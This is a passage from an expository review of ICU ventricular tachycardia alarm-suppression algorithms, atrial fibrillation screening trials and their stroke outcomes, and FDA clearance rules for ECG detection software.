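VTaC contains only events that triggered an alarm, so it can't show how much VT the monitors missed. A second algorithm can only lower the overall sensitivity:

overall sensitivity = monitor's sensitivity × share of true alarms kept

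If a monitor catches 95% of VT and the algorithm keeps 96% of its true alarms, staff hear about 91% of episodes.

The data also lack clinical information, so nobody can tell which alarms led to treatment. They don't include patient identifiers either. The official split puts each recording in either the training set or the test set, but two recordings from the same person could still be divided between them. Since August 2026, Lehman and colleagues have also provided each expert's labels, so researchers can check whether an algorithm's errors occur on the alarms that experts disagreed about.

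### Results on VTaC in 2026

Under the protocol most researchers follow, the algorithm receives only the ten seconds before the alarm, and the official test set has 482 alarms, of which 137 are true. In June, Wu, Deep and colleagues (2026), in *SL-S4Wave*, trained a network on unlabelled recordings, partly by teaching it to treat a noisy stretch and its filtered copy as the same, and then on labelled alarms. In September, Syed and Yasaei (2026) reported results in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, as did Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*.

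| Algorithm | True alarms kept | False alarms removed | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the 2015 winner | 94.2% | 62.9% | 67.3 |
| Best network in Lehman and colleagues | 92.0% | 85.5% | 80.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 94.0% | 87.0% | 83.3 |
| Syed and Yasaei, before adding their guarantee | 97.1% | 81.7% | 83.3 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | 95.8% | about 87% | 85.1 |

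(The 87% in the last row follows from the paper's other figures.)

The networks are clearly better than the 2015 rules, but their ranking is uncertain. With 137 true alarms, silencing one more of them lowers the share kept by 0.7 percentage points. Syed and Yasaei give a 95% confidence interval of 78.5 to 86.8 for their score, which includes the scores of all the other networks in the table.

*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures, with an AUROC of up to 0.973, but its task is easier because the six-minute recordings include the minute after the alarm. The paper reports that one network identified 93% of true alarms and 85% of false ones. The precision figures for that network fit these results only if about 72% of the test alarms were true, but about 71% of VTaC's alarms are false. The two classes are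 probably swapped in the paper, in which case the network kept only 85% of the true alarms.

Performance also depends on the data. On older VT alarms from the MIMIC II collection, Wu and colleagues' network kept 94% of true alarms but removed only 60% of false ones, for a score of 69.6, even after further training on labelled alarms from that collection. The same rates would score about 66 on VTaC's mix of true and false alarms, so a different mix doesn't explain the drop. MIMIC II has arterial pressure for every labelled alarm but no pulse wave from the oxygen sensor, so having the better pressure signal was not enough to maintain performance.

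### A network trained with a model of the arteries

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues tried to build the link between heartbeat and pressure into the training. Their network classifies the alarm and also has a second task, which is to estimate six quantities, including heart rate, pulse size and the stretchiness of the arteries. A simulation turns these six numbers into an arterial pressure wave. The simulation treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir that fills with each beat and drains steadily:

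C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

P is the pressure in the reservoir, Q the flow from the heart, C the stretchiness of the arteries and R their resistance to flow. Training penalises the network when the simulated wave differs from the measured one. This is meant to discourage the network from relying on ECG artefact, which has no counterpart in the pressure. The simulation is needed only during training.

When the training data included simulated noise and sensor failures, the score was 81.7 without a reconstruction task, 84.2 when an ordinary network reconstructed the pressure, and 85.1 with the physiological simulation. The last gain, 0.9 points, is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (1.65). Reconstructing other signals probably helps, but the evidence that the physiology matters is weak.

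Other details make the physiological explanation doubtful. The error in the reconstructed pressure fell by only 2–3% during training, and only 36% of the recordings include arterial pressure. The simulated heart beats at one fixed rate and strength, so it can't reproduce a pressure that collapses when VT begins. The paper argues that even a crude simulation can usefully guide training, which is possible but hard to test.

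The network's score falls more when a signal is corrupted than when it is missing. Removing the pulse wave lowered the score by 4.9 points in one run, and replacing it with noise lowered it by 6.4. When noise replaced both the pulse wave and the arterial pressure, the score fell by 10.2 points. In their conference abstract, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues call a corrupted pulse wave the most severe failure. This matters because a patient's movement can disturb the electrodes and the finger sensor at the same time.

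### Certified triage, step by step

A score describes average performance, but a hospital also needs to know how bad the errors could be. Syed and Yasaei therefore set a limit on how many suppressed alarms may be true, and test whether the evidence supports it. Their method works as follows:

1. A network estimates the probability that an alarm is true.
2. The system suppresses alarms below a low threshold, keeps those above a high one, and defers the rest for review.
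3. The user sets a budget for the harmful error. With a 5% budget, at most 5% of suppressed alarms may be true.
4. The researchers try many candidate thresholds on labelled alarms that the network did not train on. For each candidate, they count the suppressed alarms and how many of those are true.
5. From these counts they calculate an upper limit on the candidate's error rate. The candidate passes if the limit is 5% or less.
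6. They choose the passing candidate that suppresses the most false alarms. If none passes, the system suppresses nothing.

Nobody at a bedside can review an alarm within seconds, so in practice a deferred alarm would have to sound. Syed and Yasaei present the system as a research tool and don't claim it is ready for patients.

The upper limit in step 5 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose a candidate suppresses n labelled alarms and k of them are true. The bound is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

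P(k or fewer errors in n alarms, if the error rate is u) = 0.05

If the real error rate were above u, a result this good would be even less likely. The calculation is simplest when none of the suppressed alarms is true. At an error rate of 5%, each suppressed alarm has a 95% chance of being false, so the chance of n false alarms in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To certify the 5% budget, this chance must be no more than 0.05:

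0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

A single threshold chosen in advance therefore needs 59 suppressed alarms without an error.

Trying many thresholds makes a lucky pass more likely. If 59 thresholds were all slightly too risky and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95%. Real thresholds overlap, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Syed and Yasaei use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 0.05 by the number of candidates m:

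0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / m

| Candidates | Suppressed alarms needed with no errors | Needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 |
| 59 | 138 | 185 |
| 885 | 191 | 242 |

The correction is worth its drawbacks. Syed and Yasaei also tried simply picking the highest threshold whose observed error rate was within 5%, but the error rate on new alarms exceeded 5% in 10 of 15 runs. With the Clopper–Pearson bound but no correction, it exceeded 5% in 3 of the 14 runs where a threshold passed. It never exceeded 5% when they used both the bound and the correction.

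### The results, and the stricter check

On the official test set, the version of the system with 59 candidates suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones, averaged over three training runs. It suppressed 265, 259 and 256 alarms in the three runs, of which 2, 3 and 1 were true. If all the remaining alarms sounded, about 61% of the alarms staff heard would be true, compared with 28% before. The version with 885 candidates suppressed 70.4% of false alarms.

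This is a good result, but two errors among 137 true alarms are compatible with a real error rate as high as about 5%. The severity of the silenced episodes also matters, because a true alarm in VTaC may be a harmless run of five beats or the start of a cardiac arrest. The recordings continue for a minute after the alarm, so researchers could report how long each silenced episode lasted.

In the main analysis, Syed and Yasaei chose the threshold and calculated the bound on the same labelled alarms, which the correction allows. In a stricter version, they chose the threshold on one group of alarms and calculated the bound on another. On the official split, two of the three runs still passed. They then pooled all 5,037 alarms, divided them in five different ways and trained three networks for each division. Only 1 of the 15 runs passed with 885 candidates, and 6 passed with 59.

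When a run fails this check, the evidence was insufficient, so the system suppressed no alarms, true or false. Splitting the labelled alarms makes the check harder to pass because only about half of them are left for calculating the bound.

The test also gets stricter as the number of candidates grows. The 885 candidates combine 59 probability thresholds with 15 thresholds for a second score, which estimates how reliable the signals are. The second score did not improve the results, so adding it only made the test harder to pass. When Syed and Yasaei let the first group of alarms determine how many thresholds to try, 8 of the 15 runs passed. They devised this rule after seeing the larger set fail, so it needs testing on other data.

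More labelled alarms would help most. Syed and Yasaei had 1,555, and they estimate that all 15 runs would pass with about 2,000 for 59 candidates, or 4,000 for 885. At the rate UCSF recorded, 20 occupied beds produce about 1,200 VT alarms a month, so a hospital could collect 2,000 in under two months. Labelling the alarms would be more work than collecting them, since at least two experts must label each one.

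### Two different error rates

The 5% budget means that at most 5% of suppressed alarms can be true, which is equivalent to an NPV of at least 95%. A system can meet this budget and still suppress much more than 5% of all true alarms, just as the technicians in the DeepRhythmAI study had a high NPV but missed one diagnosis in five.

On the official test set, the system suppressed about 260 alarms. A 5% limit on true alarms among those suppressed would have allowed 13, or 9.5% of the 137 true alarms. The system suppressed only 1.5% of true alarms, but the guarantee does not ensure a rate that low.

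The gap widens when the budget is loosened to 10%. All 15 runs passed at that level in the main analysis, and together they suppressed 10,138 alarms, of which 690 were true. Those 690 made up 6.8% of the suppressed alarms, which is within the budget, but 16% of the true alarms.

Like any NPV target, the budget is also easier to meet where true alarms are rare. If only 4% of a unit's VT alarms were true, silencing every VT alarm would meet it. A hospital should therefore set a separate limit on the share of true alarms lost. Certifying that a system meets that limit requires many labelled true alarms, which are scarcer than false ones.

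Suppression was riskier than average for alarms with no usable pulse or pressure signal, which made up about 6% of the alarms in the 15 runs. Of the suppressed alarms in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were true, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The system could be set never to suppress these alarms, which would let through few extra false ones because the group is small.

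### Repeated alarms from one patient

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that alarms are independent. But alarms from the same patient are correlated, as beats are, and VTaC averages 2.2 alarms per recording.

Suppose a threshold suppresses 60 alarms without an error. If they come from 60 patients and the real error rate is 5%, the chance of this result is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If they come from 12 patients with five identical alarms each, the chance is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the 60 suppressions are very weak evidence that the error rate is below 5%.

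To check for this, Syed and Yasaei repeatedly resampled whole recordings instead of single alarms, and none of their pass or fail decisions changed. This is only partly reassuring, because if the data contain no suppressed true alarms, no resample will contain any either, however few patients there are. They also had no patient identifiers, so they had to treat recordings of the same person as independent.

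Real units are likely to be worse in this respect, because nothing limits a patient to five alarms. The 2015 challenge likewise included at most three alarms of each type per patient. Clifford and colleagues warn that an algorithm that uses its decisions on earlier alarms could repeat its mistakes. If it dismissed a patient's first VT, it would then be more likely to dismiss the second.

### Evidence from the bedside

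No published trial appears to have measured what happens when an algorithm silences VT alarms on a working unit. The closest is a small study from 2007, which Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) describe in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*. They programmed five combined alarms into the Philips monitors of a ten-bed heart surgery unit. The VT alarm required the monitor's own VT warning, a rise in heart rate, a 30% fall in arterial pressure within 20 seconds and a pulse above 110.

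In 564 patient-days, this alarm sounded once, correctly. A similar rule for fast rhythms from above the ventricles sounded 221 times, about 80% of the time correctly, but in only ten patients. The combined alarms ran alongside the ordinary ones, so the unit was no quieter and the study could not test whether staff responded faster. Bitan and colleagues also relied on nurses and doctors to report missed events. An alarm that requires a fall in blood pressure would miss VT in patients whose pressure does not fall at first.

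A larger UCSF study replayed stored signals from about 5,700 intensive care admissions through a newer algorithm that combines several ECG leads with blood pressure and oxygen readings. Harvey reports that the existing monitors had flagged VT in 30% of admissions and the new algorithm in 14.3%. Nurse scientists confirmed VT in 11.6%. But they reviewed only the events that the new algorithm had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many real episodes it dropped.

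## Whether better detection helps patients

A correct flag helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, confirms it and starts a treatment that does more good than harm. In the stroke unit study, the monitor correctly flagged AF in four patients, but doctors overlooked it. A watch that senses an irregular pulse with light can't confirm AF by itself, so someone has to record an ECG, and the episode may have ended by then. The patient may also refuse treatment or stop it. The usual treatment for AF is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. It prevents strokes but also causes bleeding, so someone with a very low risk of stroke can end up worse off.

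The losses at each step from detection to treatment multiply. Suppose a detector flags 95% of patients with AF, doctors notice 95% of the flags and confirm 90% of those, and 80% of the confirmed patients take the drug. Then 65% of patients with AF get treatment. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99% increases that only to 68%.

### Trials of screening for AF

Most of the evidence on whether detection helps comes from trials of screening for AF. Researchers randomly assign people with no known AF to screening or usual care, then compare how many have strokes over the following years.

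The most intensive search for AF was a Danish trial called LOOP, reported in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke* (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021). The trial enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter were assigned to have a small recorder implanted under the skin, which monitored the heart for a median of 39 months. A physician reviewed the transmissions every day, and at least two cardiologists checked each new case of AF. The team recommended an anticoagulant for anyone with an episode of six minutes or more.

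Doctors diagnosed AF in 31.8% of the monitored group and 12.2% of the control group, and 91% of the monitored patients with AF started an anticoagulant. Over about five years, 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the control group had a stroke or a clot in another artery. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in two groups, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so this result could be due to chance.

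For every 1,000 people, monitoring led to about 196 extra AF diagnoses, with 11 fewer strokes or clots and 9 more major bleeds. Neither the fall in strokes nor the rise in bleeding was statistically significant. Svendsen and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction in strokes, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Sweden's STROKESTOP trial tested much less intensive screening on many more people. It randomly assigned 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to be invited for screening or to a control group (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021, *Screening for atrial fibrillation*). Those who accepted the invitation recorded a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. After a median of 6.9 years, 31.9% of the invited group and 33.0% of the controls had died or had a stroke, a clot or a serious bleed, according to Physician's Weekly. The difference was narrowly statistically significant,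 but none of these outcomes differed significantly on its own.

*Atrial fibrillation screening for stroke prevention* (Bonander, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2025) gives stroke counts for this trial and its successor, STROKESTOP II, which used a blood test to decide who needed repeated ECGs. The more recent *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues) reports the results of AMALFI, a British trial that sent people a 14-day ECG patch by post.

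| Trial | People | Screening | Strokes: screened / control | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 6,004 | Implanted recorder | 67 of 1,501 / 251 of 4,503 | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) |
| STROKESTOP | 28,768 | Handheld ECG for two weeks | 876 / 952 | 0.91 (0.83–1.00) |
| STROKESTOP II | 28,712 | Blood test, then handheld ECG | 636 / 665 | 0.96 (0.86–1.07) |
| AMALFI | 5,040 | Patch sent by post | 69 / 64 | 1.08 (0.76–1.53) |

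(LOOP's counts include three clots outside the brain. In the other trials, the two groups were about the same size.)

The American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* (2024) reports that a US trial of a 14-day patch in 11,905 people aged 70 or over also found no reduction in strokes, but that the trial ended early because of the pandemic.

Langén, Winstén and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening*, combined seven trials, not including AMALFI, with a total of 76,458 participants. They estimate that screening reduces strokes by about 7% (risk ratio 0.932, 95% interval 0.873 to 0.996). For 75-year-olds, that means screening 148 people to prevent one stroke over ten years, but the true number could be from 79 to 2,501. When they excluded LOOP, the reduction was no longer statistically significant.

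The combined trials showed no difference in major bleeding or deaths. However, most of the data come from the two STROKESTOP trials, where the invited and control groups used anticoagulants at similar rates, so the bleeding result is weak evidence that treating many more people would be safe. In LOOP, where anticoagulant use more than doubled, the rate of major bleeding was 26% higher in the monitored group, though this could be due to chance.

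Similar anticoagulant use also makes it harder to attribute the small fall in strokes to AF detection. Langén and colleagues suggest that an invitation may prompt people to see a doctor about other risks, such as high blood pressure. STROKESTOP also offered anticoagulants to people with known AF who were not taking them, which required no new detection.

### Why more diagnoses prevent few strokes

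Part of the explanation is that many people never took up the offer. Only 51% of those invited in STROKESTOP and 49% in STROKESTOP II took part, which dilutes any effect on the participants. Bonander and colleagues corrected for this. A simple version of the correction is

ratio among participants ≈ (ratio among everyone invited)^(1 / share who took part)

For STROKESTOP, the correction gives 0.91^(1/0.513), or about 0.83. Across six trials, it lowered the pooled hazard ratio from 0.93 to 0.87 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.98). The correction assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. Even if that is true, the corrected ratio measures the benefit of attending screening, which may include better care for blood pressure as well as treatment for AF.

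The AF that intensive monitoring finds is also often very brief. Among LOOP patients whose recorder found AF, the median AF burden (the share of monitored time spent in AF) was 0.13%, or less than two minutes a day on average. *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation* reports that only 6% of the monitored group had an episode longer than 24 hours, and that short episodes seem to carry less risk than long ones.

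Occasional checks mostly miss this kind of AF. Recording twice a day for two weeks gives 28 chances to catch it. If the recordings fall at random moments, someone who is in AF 10% of the time has a 95% chance of having it recorded at least once (1 − 0.90²⁸). For someone in AF 0.13% of the time, the chance is under 4%. This helps explain why STROKESTOP's screening found new AF in only 3% of participants, while LOOP found it in nearly a third of the monitored group. A less sensitive method may find fewer patients, but a larger share of those it finds may benefit from treatment.

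Only about 20% of strokes are linked to AF, according to Svendsen and colleagues. If screening found half of the patients who would have those strokes, and treatment prevented two-thirds of the strokes in that half, total strokes would fall by about 7% (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.67). The 50% and 67% are assumptions, but the calculation shows that even fairly successful screening may have a small effect on the total. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that strokes caused by clots from the heart were relatively rare in LOOP, and that monitoring did not significantly reduce disabling or fatal strokes.

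Usual care also finds a good deal of AF, so screening often just leads to an earlier diagnosis. In AMALFI, 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the control group had an AF diagnosis after two and a half years. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) notes that doctors found more AF without the patch than the researchers had expected.

As a result, the patch added very little treatment. Averaged over everyone in each group, people spent 1.63 months on an anticoagulant in the patch group and 1.14 months in the control group. An extra half month for each of 2,520 people adds up to about 105 years of treatment. If anticoagulants prevented two strokes for every 100 years of treatment, the patch would have prevented about two strokes, too few to detect when each group had more than 60 strokes. AMALFI therefore shows that this screening programme changed care very little, but it does not show that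 treating AF is useless.

### Treating short episodes

*Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* points out that LOOP can't show how much AF justifies an anticoagulant, because the trial did not assign people to treatment according to their AF burden. Two other trials tested treatment directly in patients whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded short episodes of AF.

In *Anticoagulation with Edoxaban in Patients with Atrial High-Rate Episodes* (2023), Kirchhof, Toennis and colleagues gave 2,536 patients either the anticoagulant edoxaban or a placebo, and some of the placebo group also received aspirin. They stopped the trial early because of safety concerns and because the drug seemed unlikely to show a benefit. Strokes, clots and cardiovascular deaths were not significantly less common with edoxaban (hazard ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.08), while major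 bleeding or death from any cause was more common (1.31, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.67).

Healey, Lopes and colleagues tested apixaban, another anticoagulant, against aspirin in 4,012 patients with episodes lasting from six minutes to 24 hours. Their paper, *Apixaban for Stroke Prevention in Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation* (2024), reports a 37% lower rate of strokes and clots with apixaban. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, those on apixaban had about five fewer strokes or clots and about eight more major bleeds.

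Treatment can therefore prevent strokes even when the episodes are short, but the absolute benefit is small because the risk of stroke is already low. Whether that benefit justifies the risk of bleeding depends on the patient's other risks and on how severe the strokes and bleeds are. A disabling stroke is usually worse than a bleed that doctors can stop. A detector's report would be more useful if it included the length of each episode and the total time in AF, not just the presence of AF.

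### Watches and blood pressure monitors

Consumer devices can find AF that usual care misses. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) describes a Dutch trial of 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day for six months. Doctors diagnosed new AF in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group. The trial was much too small to measure an effect on strokes.

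*Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses Find-AF 2 Watch, a German pilot study of which atrial fibrillation episodes a watch detects. The study enrolled 155 people who had recently had a stroke and already had an implanted heart monitor, which provided a continuous record for comparison. Sixty of them received either an Apple Watch or a PulseOn device. Both use light to check for an irregular pulse and vibrate to alert the wearer.

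Sensitivity depended on how long an episode lasted and how much of the time the patient wore the device. People who charged their device less frequently wore it for longer, and it detected more of their AF. A watch can't detect an episode while it is on its charger, so a test that uses only recordings from worn watches will overstate sensitivity in daily life. The study found no significant difference between the two devices, but with only 60 people it could have missed a moderate one.

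Missing short episodes of AF may not matter much if long ones cause most strokes. Uhe says nobody yet knows how much AF is enough to matter in people who have already had a stroke.

OMRON Healthcare and UCSF are running a larger US trial of a home blood pressure monitor that also checks for AF (OMRON Healthcare, 2026; UCSF, *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?*, 2026). About 1,910 people with high blood pressure will use either this monitor or an ordinary one for six months. If the monitor signals possible AF, the participant will wear an ECG recorder for two weeks and have a blood test.

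The main outcome is how soon participants get an AF diagnosis. UCSF will also collect information on other cardiovascular events. After six months, the control group will also receive monitors that detect AF. This is fair to the participants, but it leaves no comparison group for testing whether earlier diagnosis prevents strokes over several years.

### A trial in which ECG alerts reduced deaths

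One randomised trial has linked software that reads ECGs to lower mortality. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested an alert system in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A neural network used each patient's twelve-lead ECG to estimate their risk of dying. In the intervention group, physicians received the network's report and a warning about high-risk patients.

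Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their physicians got the alert. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, and the researchers could not fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

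The network predicted the risk of death and did not detect arrhythmias. A patient could be at high risk without any abnormal rhythm, and the warning did not indicate which treatment to give. The trial is good evidence that an ECG alert can change hospital care enough to save lives, but it does not show that better detection of AF or VT would do so.

### VT alerts and deaths in intensive care

The closest evidence for bedside monitoring comes from the UCSF study that replayed stored signals through a newer VT algorithm. *Ventricular tachycardia and in-hospital mortality in the intensive care unit* (Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues, 2023) compared deaths within 30 days between patients with and without each kind of VT alert, adjusting for age, sex and six medical conditions, including heart failure and previous heart attacks.

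| At least one | Hazard ratio before adjustment | Hazard ratio after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VT alert from the bedside monitor | 1.22 | 1.06 (0.88–1.27) |
| VT alert from the newer algorithm | 1.57 | 1.38 (1.12–1.69) |
| Episode of VT that nurse scientists confirmed | 1.54 | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |

Patients with an alert from the newer algorithm therefore had a higher death rate than those without one, while an alert from the bedside monitor added little information about the risk of death beyond the patient's age and medical history. This would be expected if many of the monitor's alerts were false. But each ratio compares patients who had an alert with patients who did not, and the paper doesn't test whether the two ratios differ. Their intervals overlap, so the newer algorithm's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

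The results also can't show that VT caused the deaths. Very ill patients are more likely both to have VT and to die, and the adjustment used diagnoses from billing records instead of a measure of how ill each patient was at the time. After adjustment, patients with coronary artery disease appeared about a third less likely to die, which suggests that the adjustment left out something important.

Even if VT caused some of the deaths, a better alert would prevent them only if staff responded differently and the response worked. Prasad and colleagues did not examine what staff did after an alert. They say the algorithm needs prospective testing before hospitals use it.

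They also report that the bedside monitor gave a VT alert for only 74% of the patients with confirmed VT. It may have raised a different alarm for some of the others. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that current monitors catch nearly all VT and that false alarms are their only problem.

### Whether to require outcome trials

Uhe thinks researchers should first show that closer monitoring reduces strokes and other serious events, and the screening trials support this position. LOOP combined continuous detection, careful confirmation and high rates of treatment, but its effect on strokes remained uncertain. Accuracy tests could not have shown this because they don't measure patient outcomes.

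Accuracy tests also don't measure harm from correct findings. LOOP's recorders picked up slow heart rhythms that caused no symptoms. According to Langén and colleagues, this may have led to unnecessary pacemakers, with no difference in fainting or sudden death. Yet *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* notes that current advice on AF screening goes back to a trial that counted new diagnoses, not strokes.

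One argument against requiring outcome trials is that they take so long that a company may replace its software several times before one finishes. LOOP enrolled its first participants in January 2014 and published its results in August 2021. Trials may also need to be very large. If 5% of the control group have a stroke, a trial needs nearly 60,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 7% relative reduction. England's SAFER trial of AF screening has more than 89,000 participants at 197 general practices, according to the University of Cambridge, and its follow-up should finish in 2027.

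The other objection is that these trials don't address the choice between software and a technician to read a two-week recording that a doctor has already ordered. If both report the same arrhythmias in the same patients, treatment should be the same, and so should the number of strokes. A careful comparison of their accuracy would then be enough to choose between them.

This argument holds for software that finds the same arrhythmias as a technician. DeepRhythmAI found considerably more, and its supporters present that as its main advantage. Doctors might treat many of the extra patients it identifies, but nobody has shown that these patients benefit as much as those whom technicians already identify. An accuracy study can support the claim that the software misses fewer arrhythmias, but showing that it prevents strokes or deaths would require evidence about those outcomes.

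The objection about time is weaker in hospital, where serious events happen sooner. Lin and colleagues needed only 90 days of follow-up for each patient. For recordings made at home, a shorter trial could show whether a stroke trial is necessary. Researchers could randomly assign recordings to software or technicians, then count how many patients start an anticoagulant, receive a pacemaker or have further tests in the next few months. If those numbers hardly differ, the choice of reader is unlikely to affect strokes much. If the software leads to many more treatments, researchers would need longer follow-up to find out whether the extra treatment helps.

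## What regulators require, and a failure after release

To sell an ECG detector in the United States, a company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the detector is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It doesn't have to show that the detector prevents strokes or deaths. Most of the evidence comes from tests on stored recordings, so the weaknesses of benchmark scores affect regulators' decisions too.

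### How the FDA classifies ECG detectors

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Class I devices are low risk. Class III devices are high risk, and their makers need clinical evidence to get approval. Class II devices are in between and include most AI devices, including ECG detectors. Makers of class II devices must follow the general rules for all devices, such as reporting injuries, and usually also "special controls" written for that type of device.

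FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003) sets out the special controls for bedside arrhythmia alarms. Makers can follow its recommendations or offer equivalent assurance another way. The FDA recommends that at least three qualified cardiologists label the rhythms and that the detector be scored by AAMI's method on at least two databases. It also recommends against testing on the database used for development, which is a stricter separation than the random splits still common in research papers.

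The FDA lists five risks for these alarms: misclassified arrhythmias, errors in detecting pacemaker pulses, delayed response to a life-threatening arrhythmia, loss of an alarm, and electrical leakage. The list omits alarm burden, so a monitor could meet every recommendation and still sound far more alarms than nurses can deal with. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.1025*, a page from a US regulatory consultancy, lists more than 800 devices in the two largest categories under this rule.

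Software that reads long ambulatory recordings usually comes under other class II rules, those for electrocardiographs and "programmable diagnostic computers". Software that analyses signals sent from patients at home can also come under the alarm rule, in a category called outpatient cardiac telemetry.

Consumer ECG apps have had their own FDA category since 2018, when the agency authorised Apple's watch app. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) defines them as software that can provide information for identifying arrhythmias but is not intended to give a diagnosis. Makers must show that ordinary people can use the app from its labelling alone and understand when to seek medical care.

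The table compares these two sets of controls with those for a newer type of software, which flags possible heart disease other than arrhythmias.

| | Bedside arrhythmia alarm | Over-the-counter ECG app | Heart disease notification software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Stored recordings | People using the app in expected conditions, plus stored recordings | Real-world patient data |
| Source of test data | At least two databases, separate from development data | No minimum number of sites | At least three sites, separate from training sites |
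| Scores | Sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity, and either specificity or PPV | Measures such as sensitivity and PPV, broken down by site, patient group and equipment |
| Test with users | None specified | Can they use it and interpret the result? | Might they misinterpret the result? |

A watch app therefore needs a clinical test, while a bedside alarm normally doesn't. This is partly justified because a watch owner has no nurse to check the result. But a missed VT in intensive care is much more dangerous than a missed episode of AF at home. The FDA says it may ask for clinical data on an alarm that uses significantly new algorithm techniques. This exception matters more now than in 2003, because a neural network can fail in ways that are hard to predict from its results on two databases.

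### Clearance by equivalence

Most class II devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k). The maker names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results. If the FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", it clears the new device for sale.

A new type of device has no predicate, so its maker can ask for a De Novo classification. The FDA then assigns the device a class and writes special controls for it. Once it is classified, other companies can use the device as a predicate. Apple requested a De Novo classification for its ECG app on 14 August 2018 and received a decision 28 days later.

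A predicate can have a predicate of its own, so these comparisons form long chains. In October 2026, the FDA cleared Monebo Technologies' new ECG analysis library, which other companies build into their products. Monebo says 51 later clearances trace their predicates back to its earlier libraries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*).

Small losses could add up along such a chain. If reviewers treated a sensitivity one percentage point below the predicate's as equivalent, a line of detectors that started at 95% could fall to 90% after five generations. There is no evidence that this has happened to Monebo's descendants, and newer software is often better. Requiring each device to report its own results on standard databases helps prevent such a decline, provided that someone compares those results with the original device's.

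Companies often use an earlier version of their own product as the predicate. In December 2025, the FDA cleared version 2.0 of AccurECG, which reads single-lead recordings, as equivalent to version 1.3 (FDA, 2025). The maker had changed the operating system and programming language but kept the intended use. The product is for adults aged 22 or over whose doctors have prescribed up to ten days of monitoring, but it accepts only segments of 10 to 32.9 seconds. A person or another program must therefore choose which parts of a long recording it analyses, and however accurate it is, AccurECG will miss arrhythmias outside those parts.

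### What the DeepRhythmAI clearance covers

On 11 December 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of DeepRhythmAI, the detector that missed far fewer arrhythmias than technicians did. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* reproduces much of the public summary. The predicate was again an earlier version of the same product. The main new feature groups early ventricular beats by shape.

Medicalgorithmics tested the software on its own private database, which includes recordings from two-lead recorders and single-lead patches. It followed the AAMI and IEC scoring standards. It also tested the software's components separately and together and checked its cybersecurity, but there was no clinical study.

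In Innolitics' entry, the columns for the pass mark, the result, and the people who labelled the test data are blank for arrhythmia detection. For the new grouping feature, Innolitics reports only that accuracy met "predefined requirements". In its analysis of the predicate's clearance, Innolitics notes that the company presented no study of how the software affects its users' performance. Johnson and colleagues' paper is much more useful to a hospital choosing a detector because it gives error rates for each critical arrhythmia in 14,606 patients.

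However, the FDA's statement of intended use covers "single- or two-lead" ECGs, while all the recordings in the paper came from a two-lead device. The summary's comparison table doesn't show this difference because it describes both versions as two-lead. The company's test database included single-lead recordings, but judging whether the detector is as good with one lead would require results on those recordings.

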